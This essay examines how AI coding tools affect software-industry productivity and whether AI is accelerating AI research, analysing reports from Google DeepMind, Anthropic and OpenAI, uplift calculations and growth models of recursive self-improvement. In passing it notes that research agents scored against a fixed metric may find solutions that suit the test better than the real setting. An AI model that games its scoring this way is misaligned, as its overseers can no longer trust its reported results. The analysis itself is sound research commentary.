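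Labour productivity also has the weakness that it counts hours worked but not spending on AI. If a publisher replaces one of ten engineers with AI that costs the same and does the same work, output per hour rises by 11 per cent, but software is no cheaper to make. Total factor productivity growth, the growth in output that extra labour and capital can't explain, avoids much of this problem. Indeed Hiring Lab reports that it slowed from 1.5 per cent in 2024 to 0.8 per cent in 2025 for the American economy as a whole, even though software investment had grown by 11.1 per cent a year from 2019 to 2024. Programming is too small a part of the economy to learn much about coding tools from these figures, but the software industry needs a measure of this kind.

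Price indices can also mismeasure software output. If a program still costs $100 but has become 10 per cent more useful, its quality-adjusted price has fallen by about 9 per cent. Statisticians who miss the improvement will record no price change and no extra output. They can also overstate the improvement and the extra output. For example, a company might add an AI assistant, raise the price by 20 per cent and persuade statisticians that the product is 20 per cent better, even though half its customers never open the assistant. These errors are hard to avoid because software changes every few weeks and nobody can observe how much each update is worth.

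Free software is even harder to measure. An open-source program has no price, so it adds nothing to publishers' output however many people use it. If a client cancels a $24,000 subscription and builds its own version, the industry's measured output falls, although the client still has the software. National accounts include software that companies make for themselves, but they generally value it at what it cost to make. A tool made with AI for half the money is therefore recorded at half the value, unless the price index picks up the saving. If AI led mainly to free and home-made software, the official figures could show the industry shrinking while people had more software than before.

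### How much has already changed

The best evidence that the industry has changed is how much customers are paying. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45 per cent from the previous quarter, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Nearly 2,000 customers pay the company at least $1 million a year. Many of them pay by use with no further commitment, so they could stop if the tools were not worth it. A good part of this revenue doesn't come from coding. In February, Claude Code accounted for $2.5 billion of Anthropic's annualized revenue of about $14 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, though companies such as Cursor were also buying Anthropic's models to write code.

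A toolmaker's revenue is a software firm's cost, and companies may keep paying because they are afraid of falling behind, as an engineer quoted by The Pragmatic Engineer suspected of their own employer. The sums are also still small enough for most large buyers that they can keep paying for years without proof that the spending pays off. Half of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, but in the third quarter this came to less than 0.1 per cent of those customers' expenses.

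Both sides are right about different parts of the industry. Coding tools have already grown into a large business in two years, though margins are thinner than for ordinary software and the toolmakers' suppliers also compete with them. Engineering departments now have a computing bill that can be as large as a salary. But it is still mostly an expectation that customers will get cheaper software, or that established sellers will lose business to new firms or their own clients. Labour costs per unit of output at American software publishers were flat in 2025, and that measure excludes spending on AI. The figures for 2026 will be the first to cover a full year of capable agents.

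## What AI companies report about AI in their own research

Coding tools could be speeding up AI development even if they have changed little for the companies that buy them. The effect would appear first inside the companies that build the models, and outsiders mostly have to rely on what those companies publish. The clearest case, though a small one, comes from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which reported in 2025 that an AI system had improved code used to train the model that the system runs on.

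### AlphaEvolve and Gemini's training code

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system that improves programs by repeated trial and selection. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version automatically. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It takes an earlier version from its database, adds a few others for inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
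2. A Gemini model proposes changes to the marked code.
3. AlphaEvolve runs the changed program and scores it.
4. It saves the new version and its score, so that later rounds can build on it.

A small, fast Gemini model supplies most of the ideas, and a larger one supplies fewer but better ones. Bad ideas do little harm because they score badly and the search moves on. New versions go through easy tests first, and only the promising ones go on to harder tests.

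Google used AlphaEvolve to improve a kernel, the low-level code that carries out a single operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large grids of numbers by dividing the job into smaller pieces, and AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide it. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the kernel ran 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve also reduced the work on such kernels from weeks of expert engineering to days of automated experiments.

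Amdahl's law again explains why making the kernel 23 per cent faster shortened training by only 1 per cent. The faster kernel takes about 19 per cent less time, so it must have accounted for only about 5 per cent of training time originally. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that 5 per cent.

Novikov and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve works better when the model underneath it is better. AI therefore makes training cheaper, and better models make AI better at doing so, which gives both halves of a feedback loop. But the loop is very weak so far. On a fixed budget, a 1 per cent saving pays for about 1 per cent more training. The computing power used to train notable models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, which adds 1 per cent every two to three days.

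To repeat the saving, Google would need another piece of code with as much room for improvement. There are some candidates. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, simplified a circuit in its AI chips, and sped up another kernel, FlashAttention, by up to 32.5 per cent. In all these cases, people still decided what to improve and what counted as better, and a computer could score the result. Novikov and colleagues say the system can't handle tasks that need experiments by hand.

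### Inputs, activity and progress

The 1 per cent figure measures progress, because it shows how much AI reduced the cost of training the next model. Most of the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish measure inputs or activity instead. Inputs include the money researchers spend on agents and the hours agents run, while activity includes code merged, experiments run and tasks finished.

More inputs and activity don't have to lead to more progress, which means better models, or equally good ones for less computing. Suppose a team triples its spending on agents and runs twice as many experiments, but the extra experiments test ideas it had previously rejected as unpromising. The team may make hardly any more progress than before.

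### Anthropic's code and its staff's estimates

Claude's share of the code that Anthropic merges rose from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025 to more than 80 per cent by May 2026. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90 per cent or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. The 80 per cent figure counts only lines merged into production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It may understate Claude's share, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools rather than people.

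This figure shows who wrote the code but not how much more got done. If Claude writes 80 of 100 lines that an engineer would otherwise have typed, its share is 80 per cent even if the team finishes no sooner.

Anthropic also reports that its engineers produce eight times as much code as before, but it gives two baselines. It first compares the present with "2021-2025", and later compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. They can't both be right, because code per engineer had already started to rise in 2025. For example, if the 2025 average was twice the earlier level, the average for 2021 to 2025 was 1.2 times the 2024 level, and eight times that average would be 9.6 times the 2024 level. The 2024 baseline is probably correct, because it accompanies the detailed quarterly figures and Anthropic says code per engineer stayed constant from 2021 to 2024.

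Code per engineer also measures activity. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The company says it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, so they have less reason to pad their code than programmers with a target.

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. If respondents kept to that last condition, their estimates should exclude work that is worth doing only because AI reduces the effort, which would bring them closer to measuring the gain in value. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have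 thought carefully about the question and METR has shown that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

The median is well above the 1.4 to 2 times that METR found among technical workers outside the company. Anthropic's staff had a stronger model and more practice with it, so some of the difference could be real. But the poll records only what staff believe about their activity.

In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that made one class of API errors (failures when one program calls another) a thousand times rarer. The engineer supervising it estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The drop in errors is a real benefit, but Anthropic probably wouldn't have paid someone to spend four years on it, so the gain in value was likely much smaller than the gain in speed.

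Anthropic has also measured how often Claude Code finishes what its staff ask for. On the most open-ended tasks, its success rate rose from about 26 per cent to 76 per cent in the six months to May 2026. In one, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to a single obscure setting in about two hours. A person would normally have needed two or three days. The success rate is a more useful measure than a count of lines of code because a session counts as a success only if Claude clearly succeeded without corrections. However, another copy of Claude judges the sessions, and the rate can change when staff change the kind of work they give it.

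### Tests of Claude as a researcher

Anthropic runs the same test on every model it releases. Claude has to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

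The models' scores can be usefully compared with each other and with the researcher's because everyone starts from the same code. But the score of 52 depends on how slow that code was, so it doesn't forecast the speedup in real training. If someone had already made the starting code ten times as fast, the same final program would have scored only 5.2. Google's engineers had already tuned Gemini's kernels before AlphaEvolve started, which is probably the main reason it shortened training by only 1 per cent. The rise from 3 to 52 shows that models have become more capable, but not how much earlier versions of Claude contributed to that progress.

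In April 2026 Anthropic published a test with a much less definite task. It gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured progress as the share of the gap closed between the weak model's score alone and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing.

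The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. They also had far more working time than two people have in a week, and a scoring method written by people. They made progress on the chosen problem, but the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Agents that can try hundreds of ideas against a fixed score may find solutions that suit the test setting better than the real one.

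In a third test, of judgement, Anthropic searched real research sessions from January to March 2026 for moments when a researcher had taken a direction that led the work off course for a time. It showed various models only what had happened before that point and asked them what to do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher in 51 per cent of the 129 cases, and Mythos Preview did so in 64 per cent. With so few cases, chance could move either figure by about 8 points.

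It is easier to improve on a researcher's choice when the test uses only moments when they chose badly, so Anthropic repeated it on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well. The models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time in this second test, which also suggests that the judge was not simply favouring other copies of Claude. If the rates of 64 and 20 per cent held everywhere, Claude would win more than half of all decisions only if over two thirds of them were detours, and the actual share was presumably lower.

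The test is still useful for comparing models, since it used the same 129 moments for each. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is modest evidence that Claude's research judgement improved in five months. Like the training-code test, this test measures what models can do, not what caused the improvement.

### OpenAI's use of its own agents

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that a new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had helped to create itself. A training run produces usable versions of a model before the final one, and OpenAI's staff had used these early versions to find faults in the model's training, manage its deployment and interpret test results. This was useful engineering work, but people had planned the training run, and the work fell far short of a model designing its successor. The announcement did not give an estimate of how much sooner the model was ready as a result.

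OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, gives more systematic figures. It reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were running for a total of 3.1 workdays, or about 25 hours, for each eight-hour day a person worked. Before June, they had run for fewer hours than people worked.

Agent hours measure an input to research, so six hours spent on a hopeless approach count the same as six hours spent solving the problem. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that this running time produces 3.1 times as much science.

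A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. It lists lines of code, numbers of experiments and an index of model capabilities under "Outputs". Only the index comes close to measuring progress, since the other two measure activity. The table combines figures from September with later ones from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

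| Measure | Earlier | Later | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent workdays per human workday | Below 1 (before June) | 3.1 (mid-August) | Input |
| Median researcher's daily use of agents | Over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 (October) | Input |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile | Over $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 (October) | Input |
| Two- to four-hour tasks finished unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) | Activity |
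| Four- to eight-hour tasks finished unaided | 13% (March) | 35% (October) | Activity |

The dollar figures value the agents' work at the prices outside customers pay, not at OpenAI's own costs. Over 230 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $552,000, nearly three times the yearly cost of a $200,000 engineer. The press report *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes researchers using "up to" $23,000 a day, but that is the 90th percentile, so one in ten uses more.

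Use of agents has been growing extremely fast. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson fitted a trend to the dollar value of researchers' use, and the rise from $600 to $2,400 in about two months is consistent with that trend. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues measured the amount of text instead. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, they found that the median OpenAI researcher's agents and chatbots wrote more than 50 times as much in June 2026 as in November 2025, a doubling about every five or six weeks.

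OpenAI cautions that the dollar value can rise because staff do more, because they switch to more expensive models, or because a model or the software around it behaves differently. Spending must have grown many times over during the seven months in which the success rate on two- to four-hour tasks doubled. The extra use may still be worthwhile, but its returns are clearly much smaller than the growth in spending might suggest.

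### What the success rates measure

The task success rates are the most informative of these figures because they count only work that an agent finished without help. The hours are OpenAI's estimates of how long a person would need. Success also varies widely by type of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, which runs finished models for users.

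This spread makes the doubling from 23 to 46 per cent harder to interpret. If half of the tasks were monitoring and half were serving code, agents would succeed 52 per cent of the time at those rates. If researchers then changed the mix to 80 per cent monitoring, the success rate would rise to 68 per cent without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI did find that researchers gave agents notably more monitoring work between January and August. But researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement. OpenAI warns of such changes and says that the figures do not isolate a change in capability.

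A success rate of 79 per cent is also less useful for some jobs than for others. If an agent writes a test program that doesn't work, someone can run it and see the failure, but if it misses a fault in a training run, the company may waste days of computing before anybody notices. A person would probably still have to monitor the run.

OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments each. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The count measures activity rather than research progress. OpenAI also notes that its computing power has grown considerably over the same period, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

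Researchers at OpenAI are asking each other for less help, which is a smaller piece of evidence but may be more convincing because nobody had a reason to inflate it. The number of questions has fallen in an internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help. Several teams that held office hours for people with faulty experiments saw fewer visitors, and one has stopped holding them. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has taken over the questions. Agents do seem to be solving problems that used to interrupt both the person asking and the person helping, though this too is evidence of activity rather than results.

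The November report also includes a hypothetical question about what researchers would give up to keep their frontier coding agents. The median respondent would give up 30 per cent of their team's computing power or 40 per cent of its staff. If six people with agents do as much as ten without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times (10/6) as productive. This is within the range of METR's survey and far below the multiples for code or spending. The calculation assumes that a team's output rises in proportion to its size, and respondents did not actually have to give up any staff. They may also have imagined going back to weaker agents rather than to none, in which case the full benefit would be larger.

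### What people still do

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. It sorted its researchers' use of agents with a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the research, building code and data, running experiments, analysing results and communicating them. Use grew in every phase between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of what the agents wrote.

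The amount of text is a poor guide to importance, since a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence while the code for an experiment takes thousands of lines. Over six months, people also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four- to eight-hour range.

Anthropic describes a similar division through the tasks its staff get as they become more senior. A junior employee repairs a button, a more experienced one finds out why a network slows down under load, and the most senior decide what the team should build next. Claude can now do the first two kinds of work. Anthropic thinks people still have better judgement about what is worth working on, whether to believe a result and when to give up on an approach. People also chose the problem and how to score it in AlphaEvolve's kernel work and in Anthropic's safety experiment.

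Review also remains partly human. A Claude reviewer reads every change proposed for Anthropic's code before it merges. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, all of which people had missed. Like human review, choosing among ideas has become a bottleneck, because Anthropic's staff now come up with many more projects than they can pursue.

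People can also lose track of work they only supervise. One Anthropic employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore." A researcher who doesn't understand how an experiment ran is less able to judge whether to trust its result.

Outside tests broadly support the companies' account of what is missing. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gives an early answer of no, based on Epoch AI's new test, InnovationEval. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise reports that leading agents perform poorly at such research, and calls this an unresolved bottleneck. It leaves open whether AI would have to overcome this weakness before it could improve itself without people. If Anthropic is right that most progress comes from scaling up, finding what breaks and fixing it, a few people with good judgement could direct much automated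 work. If progress instead depends on many small choices that are hard to score, those choices would become the limit much sooner.

### The companies' interest in the story

Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents, and a report that their own engineers get several times as much done with them would be excellent advertising. The prospect of AI that builds AI also attracts investors and staff. The programmer Simon Willison commented that "RSI" (recursive self-improvement) seemed to be OpenAI's new AGI, meaning that one loosely defined goal had replaced another. He also noted that OpenAI's September report didn't spell out the abbreviation.

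AI companies also have a reason not to exaggerate, because reporting rapid self-improvement invites regulation. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its September figures over the same weekend as an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Critics can see even such warnings as self-interested, since they make the product sound powerful and established companies may be able to shape the rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), acknowledges that the company's safety work has drawn accusations of hype and regulatory capture.

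Selective reporting is probably a bigger problem than false figures. The companies decide what to measure, when to publish and which comparison to put first. Anthropic opened with the eightfold rise in code and put its results for moments when researchers had chosen well in a footnote. OpenAI changed its method for estimating success between its two reports, so readers can't simply treat the results as one series. Nobody outside the companies can rerun the analyses, and their similar findings offer limited reassurance because both companies have the same reasons to report them.

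Yet both companies also published evidence that weakens the case that AI is speeding up their research. Anthropic ran its own comparison and reported that Claude usually loses to a researcher who has chosen well. OpenAI disclosed the 25 per cent success rate on serving code and the growth in computing power that could explain its extra experiments. It also expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for agent use, code and experiments. A company has little to gain by inventing results like these, so they deserve more weight than the headline multiples.

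The figures are strong evidence that AI does a large part of the engineering at both companies and that its share has grown quickly. They provide much less information about progress. Neither company has published an estimate of the training time or computing that AI saved, as Google has for Gemini.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

A change of policy at Anthropic could produce better evidence. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. As a first small step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at making future models more capable.

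The wait that Amodei calls an experiment tests a policy and does not measure productivity. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) finds the wait hopelessly short. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of ability, in which case the six waits would total 84 days.

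The real delay would be shorter, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. If research goes r times as fast with the new model, a 14-day wait sets it back by

14 × (1 − 1/r) days.

With r = 1.2, the delay is a little over two days per model, and with r = 2 it is seven days. The delay therefore depends on how much each new model speeds up research, which is what outsiders would most like to know. If Anthropic's researchers hardly notice the 14-day wait, either the new model adds little to the old one or something other than AI assistance limits their pace.

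Anthropic could estimate r by comparing capabilities teams' work during the wait with their work just afterwards. The pledge covers only capabilities research, so staff in other areas could use the new model from the start and serve as a comparison group. If their output rose at once and capabilities researchers' output rose two weeks later, the model would be the likely cause, since a holiday or a company-wide deadline should affect both groups at the same time.

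Two weeks is long enough to count merged code and finished tasks but too short for most research results, so the comparison would measure activity better than progress. Researchers might also put off tasks that suit the new model until they can use it, which would make it look more useful than it is.

In August 2026, OpenAI limited its Astra model to more secure research environments because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59 per cent, but other models took up about 85 per cent of what was freed. OpenAI concludes that new controls shift computing power to other uses. Researchers at Anthropic could similarly fill the 14 days with work that doesn't need the new model, which would make the loss look smaller than it is.

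Random assignment would address some of this. Once the 14 days are over, Anthropic could give the model to a randomly chosen half of its capabilities researchers two weeks before the rest, much as Microsoft staggered access to Copilot. It releases only a few such models a year, so each comparison would be imprecise, but the results could be pooled. They would be useful as evidence only if Anthropic published them for every model, including any that made no measurable difference.

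## What eight times more code implies for research output

Anthropic's staff each merge about eight times as much code as they did before 2025, but the company warns that this overstates their productivity gain. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much the extra code adds to research. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

The calculation first estimates researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises the total output of a researcher's labour. An uplift of 2 means that AI is as useful as letting researchers do everything, including meetings and thinking, twice as fast. It then estimates the research speed-up, the factor by which AI raises the overall pace of AI research, which also depends on computing power.

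### From lines of code to researcher uplift

Kwa assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and that AI speeds up nothing else. The simplest version uses the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula for output that needs two inputs. If code output has risen by a factor M and coding used to take a share β of the time, researcher uplift is

U = M^β

With β at one half, doubling the code multiplies research output by the square root of 2, about 1.41. Eight times the code is three doublings, so it multiplies output by about 2.8.

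The estimate that coding took half the time is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable, and the result depends heavily on it. Eight times the code would give an uplift of 2 if coding had taken a third of the time, and 4 if it had taken two thirds.

The result depends much less on how easily code can replace other research work, such as planning experiments and interpreting them. Cobb-Douglas sets this ease of replacement, called the elasticity of substitution, at 1. Kwa also tried other values, using a constant-elasticity function like the one Demirer and colleagues fitted to GitHub records. Kwa assumed that researchers move their time to wherever it is most useful. Two of the results are below.

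| Elasticity of substitution | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 2.0 (substitutes) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If code and other work are complements, extra code is of little use without more of the other work. A researcher who used to code for 20 hours of a 40-hour week would then write eight times as much code only if coding had become about 23 times as fast. Coding would take about 7 hours a week, leaving 33 hours for other work instead of 20.

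If code can substitute for other work, the researcher shifts most of the week to coding. About 33 hours of coding at 4.8 times the old speed produces eight times as much code. The benefit is therefore about the same whether AI makes coding much faster but extra code is of limited use, or speeds it up less but extra code is more useful.

The match is so close partly by luck, because the elasticity has almost no effect when code output has risen about 7.4-fold, and eight is near that. If code output had risen twentyfold, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.4 with an elasticity of 0.5 and 4.5 with an elasticity of 1.

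Kwa also points out that the uplift would be higher if AI helped with more than code. If AI made the other half of the work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

### Wordy, low-value and enjoyable code

The calculation so far treats every line as equally valuable. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, so Kwa built a version in which the speed gain on high-stakes code is the cube root of the gain on the rest. If each kind used to take half the coding time, low-stakes coding is now 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes coding 2.8 times as fast. The uplift falls to about 2.5, which is also Kwa's central estimate. It stays between 2.33 and 2.66 as long as low-stakes code used to take between 30 and 90 per cent of coding time.

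AI may write more lines of code to do the same thing. Ten programmers in METR's first trial completed tasks both with and without AI, and they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it (95 per cent interval). Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central value. Adjusting for this reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08.

Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than a factor of two. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, then 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the second quarter. Newer models don't seem much wordier than earlier ones, so most of the rise since late 2025 should be real. This argument doesn't cover the first 2.5-fold increase. If that were all wordiness, real code per person would be 3.2 times the old level, and the square-root rule would give an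 uplift of about 1.8.

Some of the extra code is low-value work that nobody would have done by hand, like the "Cadillac tasks" in METR's transcripts. For the same reason, Epoch AI treats its estimate of the time engineers save with AI as an upper bound.

The constant-elasticity function already allows for some of this, since each extra line is worth less than the one before. Kwa also argues that low-value code can't be worthless. Suppose AI lets someone produce in one hour code that would have taken 25 hours by hand. If that person prefers this to spending the hour writing important code by hand, the AI-assisted code must be worth at least one hour of important code. Each of the 25 hours it replaces is then worth at least 4 per cent of an hour spent on important code.

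That argument, like the whole calculation, works only if people choose what is most useful. Researchers may instead write more code because working with agents is fun or because their employer encourages it. Like the programmers in METR's first trial, they may also fail to notice when AI is slowing them down.

The eightfold figure also covers everyone who contributes code, including people who build products. If their output has grown faster than researchers' output, the effect on research is smaller than Kwa calculates.

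Kwa thinks the uplift would fall below 2 only if one or more of these problems had a very large effect. Nate Rush, a co-author of METR's first trial, finds an uplift of 2 plausible but gives these problems more weight than Kwa does. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has closer to 2.5 times as much real code. The square-root rule then gives an uplift of about 1.6.

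Other estimates are close to that. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated the uplift at Anthropic at about 1.55, with low confidence. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports a similar estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These are informed guesses, made before some of the growth in code that Kwa used.

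### Why GitHub gives a lower elasticity

Kwa concludes that the elasticity of substitution at Anthropic is at least 0.5. A lower value would mean that coding had become more than 23 times as fast and took up less than 17 per cent of researchers' time, both of which Kwa considers unlikely. At an elasticity of zero, even infinitely fast coding could only double the amount of code, because each piece of code would still require the same amount of other work. Yet Demirer and colleagues found that an elasticity of 0.25 best fit the GitHub records.

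The two figures measure different things. In the GitHub model, the inputs are work from the previous stage and the human effort of checking and packaging it, and the final output is a release. Kwa's inputs are code and all other research work, and the output is research progress. A script for an experiment can be useful after one run, even if nobody polishes or releases it. A researcher can also use extra code to try ten variants instead of thinking about which one to try, so code is a better substitute for other work.

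The workers and tools differ too. Demirer and colleagues fitted their model to public projects whose programmers had autocomplete, whereas Anthropic's staff have agents that can also run experiments and review code.

The assumptions about time probably matter more. Demirer and colleagues measured output at every stage and assumed human effort stayed the same. Kwa had data only on the amount of code, and inferred its value by assuming that researchers divide their time optimally.

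Suppose a researcher still codes for half the week, but eight times as fast. If that is the best use of the week, the elasticity must be 1 and the uplift is 2.8. If the researcher keeps that split only out of habit and the elasticity is 0.25, the uplift is 1.26. Kwa suggests that Anthropic measure how its researchers divide their time, but that alone could not distinguish the two cases, because the amount of code, the coding speed and the timesheet are the same in both. Anthropic would also need to measure research results.

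The conflict also shrinks if part of the eightfold increase isn't real. The table below applies Kwa's formulas with an elasticity of 0.25, still assuming that coding used to take half of researchers' time and that they now divide their time optimally.

| Real increase in code | How much faster coding must be | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | About 270 times | 1.5% | 2.5 |
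| 4.4 times (Kwa's allowance for wordiness) | About 31 times | 7% | 2.3 |
| 2.5 times (Rush's figure) | About 6 times | 20% | 1.9 |

The first row is absurd, but the last is easy to believe. Kwa's minimum of 0.5 therefore holds only if most of the extra code is real. If Rush is right about the code, an elasticity of 0.25 would fit Anthropic as well as GitHub.

### From researcher uplift to research speed-up

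Researchers who work faster still have to wait for experiments, and those need computing power. Greenblatt's rough formula for combining the two is

research speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

To isolate the effect of AI assistance, Kwa holds computing power fixed, so the second term is 1. An uplift of 2.83 then speeds up research by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Doubling the pace of research would require an uplift of about 3.5.

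The weights are also a judgement. Greenblatt considers labour weights of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, and these would change the 1.77 to 2.1 and 1.4 respectively. This uncertainty matters about as much as the dispute over how much of the code is real.

Unlike Kwa, Greenblatt also converts the research speed-up into a speed-up in overall AI progress. Greenblatt estimates that about a third of AI progress comes from using more computing power to train models, which faster research doesn't affect. Only the other two thirds speed up, so research that is 1.77 times as fast makes AI progress about 1.5 times as fast (2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3).

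| Researcher uplift | Research speed-up | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess) | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| 2.83 (Kwa's simplest version) | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff poll) | 2.14 | 1.76 |

On this reckoning, AI progress would not double until the uplift reached about 5.3.

Research could speed up much more than this for other reasons. In Kwa's example, computing power grows eightfold in two years while the uplift reaches 3.5. Research then goes 5.1 times as fast, but AI assistance accounts for only a factor of 2.

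### Anthropic's own estimate

Under its safety policy, Anthropic treats an AI-caused doubling in the pace of AI progress as a warning sign of a feedback loop. Kwa quotes Anthropic as saying that its acceleration is "well short of" such a doubling, and attributes the quote to the April 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. The wording appears in the June card for Claude Mythos 5, where Anthropic adds that the acceleration is mostly in engineering and not in research judgement.

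Anthropic's statement doesn't contradict Kwa's estimate, because an uplift of 2.8 speeds up AI progress by only about half. But the April card is harder to reconcile with Greenblatt's weights. Anthropic reported there an average uplift of about 4 from its staff survey and estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times that, or about 40. This implies a weight on labour of about 0.19, so an uplift of 4 would make progress just 1.3 times as fast. Greenblatt, however, thinks an uplift of 40 would far more than double the pace. Anthropic hasn't published the model behind its figure.

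The survey may also be wrong. METR told Anthropic in September that it suspected staff had overestimated their gains. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey, from Anthropic's February risk report, for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

Anthropic has some evidence that doesn't depend on its staff's opinions, because it tracks its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The trend in scores became 1.9 to 4.3 times as steep with Mythos Preview, depending on where Anthropic placed the break. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the change to human research done without much help from AI, but it kept the details secret. Claude Mythos 5 and 5.1 then scored about as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had, which looks more like a single jump than a continuing acceleration.

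In July, Anthropic again reported no dramatic acceleration caused by AI. It reached the same conclusion in its August risk report, but with less confidence, according to SiliconANGLE. In September's card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling, but it repeated its August mention of "early signs of potential acceleration" and warned that its measures would be slow to pick up a recent change. METR tested the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

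Anthropic also believes that its use of AI has been a key factor in "maintaining the current rate of progress". If new discoveries are getting harder to make, researchers could become two or three times as productive while their models improve no faster than before. A steady trend in model capabilities is therefore good evidence against self-reinforcing acceleration, but weak evidence against a large increase in researchers' productivity.

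## Growth models of AI that improves AI

Kwa's calculation estimates how productive researchers are at one moment. Growth models also account for how much harder discoveries become over time. Cunningham and colleagues built one to work out how much better AI must get at helping AI research before acceleration becomes self-sustaining, meaning that progress keeps speeding up without more human researchers or computing power.

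### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

The model extends a theory of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, and let R be research effort, which combines human researchers, AI agents and the computing power for experiments. In a simple version of the theory, the amount by which A rises each year is proportional to

R^λ × A^φ

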